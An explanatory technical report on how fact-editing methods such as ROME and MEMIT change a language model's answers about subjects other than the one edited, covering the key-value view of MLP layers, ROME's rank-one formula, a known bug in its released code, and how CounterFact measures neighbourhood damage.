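# How Editing One Fact in a Language Model Changes Its Answers About Other Subjects

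## What a fact edit is and when it has reached too far

A fact edit is a change to a trained language model that gives it a new answer to one factual question and ideally leaves its other answers unchanged. Language models learn many facts from their training text, but some are wrong and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to fix a few of them is expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to change single facts directly, often by rewriting a small part of the model's weights (the numbers set during training). But an edit aimed at one subject can also change the model's answers about others. This report calls such changes "bleed" when the edit gives no reason for them.

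Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). To test whether a model holds the fact, they write the subject and relation as the start of a sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and check which next word the model makes most probable. An edit keeps the subject and relation and swaps the object. In the standard example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model also continued a prompt about getting to the tower from Berlin as if the tower stood in Rome.

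Suppose someone asks the same model where the Louvre is. The edit was not meant to change this answer, so if the model has become more likely to say Rome, the edit has reached too far.

### Tokens, keys and values

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, becomes the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, or feed-forward layer, which then works on each token's vector separately.

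The MLP consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix turns the token's vector into a longer one, typically with four times as many entries, and the function shrinks many of those entries or sets them to zero. The second matrix converts the result back to the original length, and the model adds it to the token's existing vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that the MLP works like a memory, in which the first matrix acts as a set of pattern detectors and the second supplies what goes with each pattern. They sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 training snippets that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every detector. In layers 1 to 9 the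 patterns were mostly superficial, and often the snippets ended in the same word. In layers 10 to 16 the snippets more often shared a topic, such as television shows. Two pieces of text can therefore activate the same detectors because they end alike or because they mean similar things. Both kinds of similarity come up again in the discussion of bleed, although this study did not edit any facts.

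The word "key" has two meanings in these papers. For Geva, Schuster and colleagues, each detector's key is its row of weights in the first matrix. Meng and colleagues use "key" for the entire vector of activations that enters the second matrix, and "value" for the vector that the matrix returns. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats the activations as the keys. This report does the same, so a key is the address the layer uses to look something up, and a value is what it returns. An edit of the kind Meng and colleagues proposed changes the second matrix so that the tower's key returns a different value. The matrix has no separate slot for the tower, since every key is multiplied by the same weights.

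Meng and colleagues used a procedure they named causal tracing to find which token supplies the key in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They fed the model 1,000 true statements, added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and then restored internal states to see which ones brought the right answer back. The noise lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, over runs of ten layers, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The results point to the subject's last token, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower", as the source of the key.

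The last token makes sense as the place because the model reads from left to right, so that token is the first with access to the whole name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens there in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. First, the early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. For "Iron Man", that vector in GPT-2 XL points to words like "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Then information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers uses it to extract the matching attribute. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut the share of subject-related words in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

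One consequence is easy to miss. In a prompt that opens with the tower, the model computes the tower's key before it has read what the question is. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author tried out such edits by hand, makes the same observation. The key is an address for a subject, and the relation only comes in through the choice of the new value. This makes a shared relation a less obvious route for bleed than a shared name. (If the prompt puts the relation first, as in "The native language of Montesquieu is", attention can carry some of it into the key.)

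This account has exceptions even in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues show in their appendix that the decisive token for "Windows Media Player" is "Windows", and that the word "Electric" matters little for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". The account may also apply less well to other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models hold factual associations more in attention than in the MLP. Nearly all the classic editing experiments used GPT-type models, so the account fits their results, but I would be more cautious about assuming it holds for other models.

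### Bleed and wanted consequences

Many changes outside the edited sentence are desirable. Meng and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model should direct the tower's visitors to Rome, but it should not place every other attraction there. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, named the desirable follow-on changes ripple effects. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too.

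Some of the wanted changes are to answers about other subjects. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, an edit moves the city of Rome from Italy to France, so the Colosseum has to be in France as well. A changed answer about a different subject is bleed only when the new fact, taken as true, gives no reason for the change. For example, an edit that moves a tower gives no reason for the Louvre's location to change, so a new answer about where the Louvre is would be bleed.

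It is not always this clear whether an edit has reached too far. *But is it really in Rome?* raises the question of which tower "the famous tower in Paris" should refer to after the edit, and the made-up fact does not determine the answer. Tests of bleed mostly avoid this problem by asking about subjects whose answers clearly should not change.

An edit can also damage other facts about the edited subject, such as the tower's height or designer. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, score these facts separately from facts that share only the relation, which is useful because some published figures mix the two. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, sort the facts around each edit into those that should change and those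 that should not. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the first group changed correctly, and the model lost the right answer on 64.7% of the second. The second figure is not a rate of bleed into other subjects, because the benchmark they used, from Cohen and colleagues, tests preservation largely on the edited subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues' own example of a fact to preserve is the nationality of the player whose team the edit changes.

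### How two subjects can overlap

Bleed should be more likely when the other subject has something in common with the edited one. The two can overlap in at least five ways, and the tower provides an example of each.

| What the other subject shares with the Eiffel Tower | Test prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | The Bolshoi Theatre is located in the city of | Moscow |
| The relation and the old object | The Louvre is located in the city of | Paris |
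| Part of the name | Gustave Eiffel was born in the city of | Dijon |
| The final token | The Willis Tower is located in the city of | Chicago |
| Meaning | The Statue of Liberty is located in the city of | New York |

A subject that overlaps with the edited one usually does so in several ways. The Willis Tower shares a final token with the Eiffel Tower, but it is also a tall landmark, and the prompt asks about the same relation. The Louvre shares the relation, the old object (Paris) and much of the meaning. If an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome also makes the model place the Louvre there, we can't tell from that alone which overlap was responsible.

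This limits what the most common test can show. CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, draws its neighbours from subjects that share both the relation and the old object, as the Louvre does. *AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduced a later editing method, describes the same prompts as covering "distinct but semantically related subjects". Both descriptions are fair, so a bad result on these prompts could have either explanation.

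### Three measures of the change

The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour prompts on which the edited model gives the true object a higher probability than the edit's new object. For the Louvre, the model passes if "Paris" is more probable than "Rome", even if "London" is now more probable than either. Meng and colleagues measured 78.1% for GPT-2 XL and 83.0% for GPT-J before any edit, so those scores, rather than 100%, are the baselines for the edited models.

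The neighbourhood magnitude is the probability of the true object minus that of the new one, averaged over the prompts. Before editing, it was 5.0 percentage points for GPT-2 XL and 7.3 for GPT-J. Because the average gap is so small, a slight change in the probabilities may be enough to make the new object more likely than the true one on many prompts.

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unedited and the edited model. If P(w) is the probability of next token w before the edit and P′(w) is its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(w) × log(P(w) / P′(w)). It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions become more different. They added it because an edit that placed the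 Louvre in Rome also raised GPT-2 Medium's scores for related words such as "Vatican", which neither of the older measures detects.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three can conflict. It uses the prompt about the Louvre after each of three different edits to the tower, and treats all the remaining words as a single outcome.

| | Paris | Rome | Vatican | All other words | Passes the score? | Magnitude | KL divergence |
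|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | Yes | 0.58 | 0 |
| Edit A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.34 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Edit B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 | No | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Edit C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Edit A raises the probability of "Rome" from 2% to 30%. A user who lets the model pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities would now often read that the Louvre is in Rome, yet the neighbourhood score is unchanged. Edit B does almost the same damage but fails on that score. Edit C doesn't change the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome", so neither the score nor the magnitude shows its effect, even though its divergence is the largest of the three.

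Something like edit A happens in practice. *But is it really in Rome?* describes an edit that changed GPT-2's answer about what cheese is made from to something other than milk. The edit also lowered the probability of "milk" for cheddar, feta and gouda. In the post's reported comparison, "milk" was still more probable than the alternative for these cheeses, so a neighbourhood score would have counted them all as unharmed.

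The divergence also has a weakness, because it counts harmless changes such as a shift from "Paris" to "central Paris". For ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, on GPT-J, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report a divergence of 3.5 millionths and a fall of about 0.02 in the magnitude. These values are inconsistent under the definition above, since a divergence that small would keep the fall below 0.003. Their calculation probably also averages over the vocabulary. The published divergences can still be used to rank methods, but they do not measure the absolute size of the change.

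### The main editing methods

Takahashi and colleagues sort editing methods into those that use an external store to adjust the output and those that change the weights. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt.

- In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to use it.
- SERAC keeps edits in a store outside the model and consults them when a question comes in.
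- Fine-tuning (FT) trains the weights of one layer further on the new fact until the model produces it.
- Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L or FT+L) does the same but caps how far any single weight may move.
- KE and MEND each train a second network that predicts which weight changes will produce the edit.
- Knowledge Neurons picks out individual MLP units that seem tied to a fact and alters the weights attached to them.
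- ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites the second matrix of one middle MLP layer so that the subject's key returns a new value.
- MEMIT spreads that kind of change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.
- AlphaEdit restricts the change so that a chosen set of other keys still returns the values it returned before.

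## How writing one key-value pair changes what other keys return

A ROME edit changes weights that the layer applies to every key, so editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower can change what the layer returns for the Louvre. The size of that change follows from ROME's formula with a little algebra. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also treat the layer as a store of keys and values, so much of the same reasoning applies to them.

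### The three steps of an edit

The first step finds the tower's key, k*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* explains that the key varies somewhat with the words before the name, so the method runs the model on the name with several different random prefixes and averages the keys at the name's last token. In GPT-2 XL, it takes these keys from layer 18. The appendix lists ten prefixes of five tokens and ten of ten tokens, though the main text mentions 50. Without prefixes, a combined score for success, paraphrases and neighbours fell from 89.2 to 86.1, and adding longer ones raised it only to 89.3.

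The second step searches for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer returned it at the last token of the tower's name. The search adjusts v* for up to 20 rounds of gradient descent and leaves the weights unchanged. It minimises two terms. The first is the negative log-probability of "Rome" after the edit's prompt, averaged over the random scraps of text. The second is the KL divergence between the unedited and edited predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", which discourages a v* that changes what kind of thing the model treats the tower as. Both terms depend only on predictions about the tower, so neither penalises a v* that would do harm if the layer added part of it elsewhere. Any protection for the Louvre therefore has to come from the third step.

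In the third step, ROME solves for a new matrix, W_new, that returns v* when it receives k*. Many matrices do this. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the layer's outputs for ordinary text, measured as the sum of squared changes over the keys of ordinary tokens. (Meng and colleagues describe it as keeping the errors on stored values small, on the assumption that the old matrix W already fits those values as well as any matrix can. The answer is the same.)

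The solution uses a matrix C that summarises the keys ordinary text produces. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of a key's i-th and j-th entries, averaged over many tokens. C is called the uncentred covariance because it is computed without subtracting the mean. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys at tokens in random Wikipedia articles, including every token, whether a name or a comma.

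Minimising the disturbance under the constraint W_new k* = v* gives a condition on the change: (W_new − W) C must equal some column vector Λ times k* written as a row. Multiplying on the right by the inverse of C leaves W_new − W = Λuᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k*. The constraint then determines Λ, because Λ times the dot product u · k* has to make up the difference between v* and what the layer returned before. The result is

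W_new = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ / (u · k*), with u = C⁻¹k*.

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. C can be either a sum or an average over tokens, because its scale cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction.

### What every other key receives

Suppose the layer now receives another key, k, say the one for the Louvre. Multiplying it by the new matrix gives

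W_new k = W k + (v* − W k*) × (u · k) / (u · k*).

The first term is the old output. The second is the vector added to the tower's output, multiplied by the relative key similarity, which is the fraction of the edit that applies to the other key. For the tower itself, this fraction is 1. If it is 0.3 for the Louvre, the layer adds 30% of the tower's change to its output for the Louvre. The output is unchanged only if u · k is zero.

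The formula for this fraction includes neither the relation nor the old object. If the subject comes at the start of the prompt, the fraction for the Louvre is the same whether the question is about its city or its architect, so any difference between the two answers has to arise in later layers.

A toy case with two-entry keys shows what C does. Suppose the ordinary text has five tokens, four with the key (1,0) and one with the key (0,1). Summed over these tokens, C is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The edited subject's key is k* = (1,1), which overlaps with both the common key and the rare one. Suppose also that the layer outputs a single number, the new object's lead over the true object in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The edit has to raise this lead by 10.

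Here u = (0.25, 1) and u · k* = 1.25, so the edit adds 10 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (2, 8) to the two weights. The edited key gets 2 + 8 = 10, as intended. If the method ignored C, it would add 5 to each weight.

| Key | Fraction received | Added to the new object's lead | Fraction without C | Added without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), edited | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| (1,0), shares the common direction | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
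| (0,1), shares the rare direction | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 |

Suppose a neighbour's true object scores 4 higher than the new object before the edit. If the neighbour's key is (1,0), the edit adds 2 to the new object's score and the answer stays the same. If the key is (0,1), the edit adds 8 and the answer changes. Without C, the answer would change for either key.

Over the five ordinary tokens, the squared changes add up to 80 with C (4 × 2² + 8²) and to 125 without it. C reduces the total change but shifts more of it onto a direction that ordinary text seldom uses, so a subject that depends on this direction changes more than it would without C. The Louvre may not appear among 100,000 random tokens of Wikipedia, in which case ROME's sum gives it no weight of its own. If famous landmarks share a direction that little other text uses, C will increase the change to them, as it does for the key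 (0,1).

If C is an average, the squared fraction of an edit that reaches an ordinary token has a mean of exactly 1 / (u · k*). The average of k · C⁻¹k over these tokens is the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. If an edited subject had this average value, a random token would typically receive about 1/80 of the edit, or a little over 1%. This is only a rough guide, because k* is an average and names are not typical tokens. But it may explain why an edited model can still write good prose while giving wrong answers about a few subjects.

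The fraction can be negative, in which case the edit pushes the other subject away from the new object, and it can also be larger than 1. It also depends on which of the two keys is edited. In the toy case, editing (1,1) passes 0.2 of the change to (1,0), but editing (1,0) would pass all of its change to (1,1). So an edit to the Louvre might affect the tower much more than an edit to the tower affects the Louvre.

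### From the edited layer to the answer

The formula is exact for the output of the edited layer. The toy case also assumes that 0.8 of the change produces 0.8 of the effect on the logits, which is an approximation. In GPT-2 XL, 29 more layers follow layer 18. Attention has to carry the change to the end of the prompt, and the later MLPs can strengthen or weaken it. The search for v* also tested its effect only at full strength and only on the tower. For another subject, half of the change might do almost nothing, or it might be nearly as effective as the whole if the search changed v* more than the edit required.

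The edited matrix processes the prompt's other tokens as well as the subject's last token. Each of these other tokens, including the words that express the relation, receives its own (usually small) fraction of the change.

The approximation correctly predicts the general pattern, in which bleed should be worst for subjects whose keys resemble the edited key and whose true object had only a narrow lead. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbours partly because they expected subjects with the same relation and object to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space, and so to be more exposed to what they call "linear methods".

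### When the denominator is too small

The change in what each other key returns is divided by u · k*, so an error in that divisor affects all of them. The code that Meng and colleagues released contains such an error, which two groups found independently in 2024.

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) compared the code with the published formula. The formula uses the averaged key k* throughout, but the code uses it only to compute u. In two other places, the code uses k₀, the key of the plain prompt with no random text in front. Another subject with key k then receives (u · k) / (u · k₀) of the change. If k₀ and k* are similar, the substitution has little effect. If they are nearly at right angles after accounting for C, the denominator approaches zero and every fraction becomes very large.

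Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured the denominator for 1,000 random CounterFact edits and for a set of edits known to wreck the model. In GPT-2 XL it averaged 9.60 for the random edits and 0.04 for the destructive ones. In GPT-J the averages were 12.78 and 0.04. With a denominator 240 times smaller, as in GPT-2 XL, a key that would normally receive 1% of an edit would receive more than twice the whole edit. One destructive edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 69 to about 26,000. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity for the same group of edits was 71.

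Nearly all the destructive edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject that opened the prompt. The first token of a text has nothing before it to attend to, and in these models its key differs greatly from the key of the same word later in a text. With the corrected code, these edits no longer destroyed the models, but only 5% of them succeeded in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. The formula also explains these low rates. The test prompt began with the bare subject, whose key was so unlike k* that the edit barely changed what it returned. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised the success rate to 100% in both models.

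Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found that correcting the error in the released code raised the neighbourhood score from 75.8% to 80.6%. Total collapses probably don't explain all of this gain. If a collapsed model still passed half of its neighbour prompts by chance, about one edit in six would have had to collapse to account for it. It seems more likely that smaller mismatches between the two keys slightly increased the bleed from many edits. In GPT-2 XL, the correction raised the score only from 75.8% to 76.4%. Figures from the original code may therefore overstate the bleed from the method as published, particularly on GPT-J.

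### How much overlap a neighbour can tolerate

A neighbour's answer can survive some overlap, as the key (1,0) did in the toy case. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, tried to express the limit as a formula. They work with the raw whitened similarity k · C⁻¹k*, before any division by the edited key's similarity to itself. In their lemmas, the similarity of an unrelated key must satisfy

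|k · C⁻¹k*| ≤ m / (D × A × L).

Here m is the neighbour's margin, which is how far the logit of its own answer exceeds that of the edit's new object. D is the largest distance between the new object's output vector and any other word's, where a word's output vector is the one the model uses to compute its logit. A is the norm of an attention layer's value matrix, which limits how much that layer can stretch a vector, and L is the length of v*. The limit on overlap is higher for a neighbour with a larger margin, and a longer v* lowers it for every neighbour.

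The bound depends on some strong assumptions. Yan and colleagues assume that the edited layer influences the answer only through one attention layer that leads straight to the output. They acknowledge that a real signal passes through more layers, but argue that the direct route should be the main focus. They also drop the attention weight, which is equivalent to setting it to its maximum of 1. Multiplying the norms assumes the worst case, in which every vector points in the most damaging direction. Under these assumptions, the algebra shows that a neighbour below the limit keeps its answer, while one above it may or may not. The paper presents the inequality as something a successful edit must satisfy, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports.

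The lemma also does not match ROME's own formula. It treats the disturbance as the raw similarity times v*, whereas ROME adds the relative similarity times v* − W k*. With ROME's terms substituted, the limit becomes the neighbour's margin divided by the largest effect the full edit could have on it. In the toy case that is 4/10, or 0.4, which lies between the safe neighbour at 0.2 and the lost one at 0.8. Yan and colleagues found unrelated passages whose keys come close to those of edited subjects, but they do not calculate the limit for a real model, so their theory does not show how many of these passages would get a wrong answer.

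The second bound in their analysis may be more useful than the first. An edit should also work when someone uses another name for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", so the other name's key needs at least a certain similarity to k*. An edit can meet both requirements only if the keys of the subject's other names are closer to k* than the keys of unrelated subjects are.

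In Llama-2-7B, a subject's key often changes substantially when its name is rephrased or its context changes. Yan and colleagues compared layer 5 keys for 100 CounterFact subjects, normalising similarity so that a subject scored 1 with itself. Rephrased names and names with shuffled tokens mostly scored below 0.4, and some were no closer to the original than random keys. With a long unrelated passage next to the prompt, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A longer v* would help the edit reach these distant versions of the name, but it would also change the outputs for every neighbouring key more. The values that ROME wrote into Llama-2-7B were much longer than the ones they replaced.

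Their proposed remedy gives some evidence that the conflict is real. They trained a small add-on network to move the keys of alternative names closer to k*, and tested it partly on names not used in training. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, success on these new names rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, while the share of related facts that the edit left intact fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. The trade-off was much worse with EMMET, another weight-editing method, on Qwen2-7B, where success on new names rose from 70.5% to 89.2% but the share of related facts left intact fell from 92.5% to 76.4%.

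### Superposition and the condition for a lossless edit

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked in *Knowledge in Superposition* when an edit would cause no interference. They derive the same fraction from the same formula and interpret it geometrically. Multiplying every key by C to the power −½ "whitens" the keys, rescaling them so that keys from ordinary text spread evenly in all directions. u · k is then the dot product of the two whitened keys, which is zero when they are at right angles. An edit therefore leaves another subject's output exactly unchanged only if the two subjects' whitened keys meet this condition.

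Real models can't keep the keys of every pair of subjects at right angles, because a space of 6,400 dimensions has room for at most 6,400 directions that are all at right angles to one another. CounterFact alone has 20,391 subjects, more than the 6,400 entries of a key in GPT-2 XL or the 16,384 in GPT-J. A network can still represent more things than it has dimensions by using directions that are *nearly* at right angles, which is called superposition, but these directions interfere with one another a little.

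Interference adds up over successive edits. Hu and colleagues show that after n edits, the output for an untouched key has moved by the sum of n changes, each multiplied by its own fraction. They expect this sum to grow in proportion to the number of edits. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because the fractions they measured were spread around zero, so positive and negative contributions would partly cancel. But interference did increase with more edits. When Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it lost them. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar decline with the corrected code. GPT-J's neighbourhood score was 80.6% when they tested 5,000 edits separately but 59.5% when they applied all 5,000 to the same model.

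### Measuring the overlap between real subjects

Hu and colleagues measured the fraction for 128 facts from CounterFact, chosen at random from those that all their models could complete. They took the key at each subject's last token and calculated the relative key similarity for every ordered pair of keys. They did this in 11 models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

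Keys overlapped to some extent in every layer examined in every model. The overlap was close to zero for most pairs of keys but far above zero for a few. Whitening the keys was important for seeing this. In the last layer of the two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw keys did not.

Hu and colleagues list the strongest overlaps for layer 0 of four models. In GPT-2 Small, 0.98 of any edit written to the key for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky also appears at the key for the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 0.87 carries over in the other direction. In GPT-J, both figures are 1.00, as are those for "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", which come from rival companies. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model has bound closely related knowledge together. They say that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French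 would also change Bukovsky's to French, but they report no test of this.

The GPT-J figures have a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token, and any two names that end in the same token must have identical keys there. "10.1" and "8.1" both end in "1", and the other pairs with a score of 1.00 have similar or identical endings, so these examples are probably about spelling more than knowledge. They also come from a layer far below the one that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. By that depth, many layers have had the chance to add information from the rest of the name to the key.

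### Whether larger models have less overlap

Hu and colleagues conclude that overlap shrinks as models grow. Their main evidence is the kurtosis of the similarities, a statistic that is high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with size. It was also higher in early layers than in late ones, which they interpret as more overlap in the later layers. The Llama-2 models had low kurtosis for their size compared with GPT-2 and Pythia, so size is not the only influence.

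Kurtosis is an awkward measure here because it describes a distribution's shape and ignores its scale. If every similarity became ten times larger, far more of each edit would reach other subjects, but the kurtosis would not change. A handful of names with the same final token can also raise it on their own, which may partly explain why it is so high in early layers.

The lists of the strongest pairs are more direct evidence, although they cover only layer 0. The twentieth-highest similarity was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J, so moderate overlaps were weaker in the larger models. The strongest overlaps persisted in GPT-J, where seven pairs scored 1.00 in both directions and the next-highest score was 0.13. One of the seven is the University of Washington paired with itself, because it appears twice in the sample. GPT-J also has a different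 layer design, so comparing it with the GPT-2 models does not isolate the effect of size.

In the results that Meng and colleagues published for four models, ROME did not consistently harm neighbours less as model size increased. It lowered the neighbourhood score by 3.1 points in GPT-2 Medium, 2.3 in GPT-2 Large, 2.7 in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. One would expect smaller falls in larger models if they separated their keys better in the layers that ROME edits. The error in the released code probably explains some of GPT-J's larger fall. Subtracting Gupta and colleagues' corrected score from Meng and colleagues' unedited score gives a fall of about 2.4 points, though the two scores come from different samples. Even that fall is about the same as the one in GPT-2 Large, which has roughly an eighth as many parameters as GPT-J.

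## Subjects that share the edited relation

The neighbourhood scores quoted so far come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced in 2022. Every neighbour in it is a subject asked about with the edited relation, so the dataset seems well suited to testing whether bleed follows a relation, but the meaning of a lower score depends on how the dataset picks those subjects and on what the model could answer before the edit.

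### How CounterFact chooses neighbours

Each record starts from a true fact in ParaRel, an older collection with several hand-written phrasings for every relation. Meng and colleagues chose the new object from those ParaRel lists for the same relation, so one city replaces another. They then searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation to the old object. For the Eiffel Tower's location, the search might return the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. They put these subjects into the relation's phrasings and sampled ten of the resulting prompts.

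Record 1067 changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its ten neighbour prompts cover nine organisations, because two of them ask about Agricultural Bank in different words. The others are the television channels TRT Haber and TRT Avaz, the airline AnadoluJet, the sports clubs MKE Ankaragücü and Gençlerbirliği, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and the National Intelligence Organization. The test compares the probabilities of "Ankara" and "Glasgow" after each prompt. If "Ankara" is more probable after eight of the ten, the record scores 80%.

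None of the nine neighbours is a university, so they have less in common with the edited subject than the Louvre has with the Eiffel Tower. But most of their names are recognisably Turkish, and one contains "Ankara", so a model could prefer "Ankara" to "Glasgow" for them without knowing where any of the organisations has its headquarters. The name "Agricultural Bank" has no such clue, and a model might favour "Glasgow" for it even before the edit.

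Five of the ten prompts put the relation before the subject ("The headquarters of ..."), as the edit's own prompt does. This order may make the neighbour's key slightly more similar to the edited one.

### What ROME does to the neighbours

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on four models, applying each edit to a fresh copy. The magnitudes are in percentage points.

| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Magnitude before | Magnitude after |
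|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 74.9 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 75.7 | 73.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 75.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 83.0 | 78.9 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

The falls are small but unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals before and after editing do not overlap for any of the models. The GPT-2 XL test used 7,500 records, or 75,000 neighbour prompts, so its fall of 2.7 points means that about 2,000 fewer prompts passed after editing. The number that went from pass to fail could be higher, because an edit can also turn a failure into a pass. These results come from ROME's uncorrected code, which matters most for GPT-J.

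The magnitude fell by about 16% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J. Either average could come from a slight shift on every prompt or a large shift on a few. If the whole fall in GPT-2 XL came from 2.7% of the prompts, the gap on each of those would have shrunk by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues measured overlaps that were near zero for most pairs of subjects and large for a few. This makes a large shift on a few prompts more plausible, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

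Edits did little measurable damage to answers about random facts. On zsRE, an older set of questions in which each edit comes with one unrelated fact, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly both before and after ROME edits. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE is not a sensitive test, because an edit is most likely to change answers about related subjects. I think that is right, although other differences also affect the comparison. zsRE counts an answer as correct only if the right word is the most probable of all, and a model that gets only a quarter of the questions right has fewer correct answers that an edit could change.

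### Why the unedited model is the baseline

GPT-2 XL fails 24.6% of neighbour prompts after a ROME edit, compared with 21.9% before it. The net increase is 2.7 percentage points, so counting every failure after the edit as bleed would overstate the edit's net effect about ninefold.

The early failures on neighbour prompts have little to do with the subjects being neighbours. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false new object a higher probability than the correct one on 22.2% of the edit prompts, almost the same rate as on the neighbour prompts. In GPT-J, the rates were 16.3% on edit prompts and 17.0% on neighbour prompts. The neighbours share the edited subjects' relation and correct answer, and both groups seem about equally hard for the model.

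Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give a more direct explanation. They tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 2,000 CounterFact neighbour prompts, and a second model judged that only 51% of its responses agreed with the dataset's answers. Llama passed the neighbour comparison on 97.6% of the prompts where its response agreed with the dataset and on 81.2% of the rest. By these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the unedited model's failures were on prompts where its answer disagreed with the dataset's.

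The 81.2% also means that a pass is weak evidence of knowledge, because the model usually ranked the right object above the false one even when it would have answered with something else.

Even with a baseline, the score can miss some damage. If "Glasgow" is already ahead for Agricultural Bank, an edit that puts it much further ahead doesn't change the score. It would lower the magnitude, so it helps to report both the score and the magnitude.

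### Whether the relation or the old object does the damage

CounterFact's scores cannot show whether sharing the edited relation is enough for a subject's answers to change, because its neighbouring subjects also share the old object. For an edit that replaces Paris as a landmark's location, one could compare answers about the Louvre, which is also in Paris, with answers about a subject such as the Bolshoi Theatre, which is in Moscow.

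Neither the relation nor the old object plays a direct role in ROME's formula, but both could still matter indirectly. Subjects that share a relation are often the same kind of thing, such as organisations with headquarters, and those that also share an object may have a country or city in common. Either similarity could make their keys more alike.

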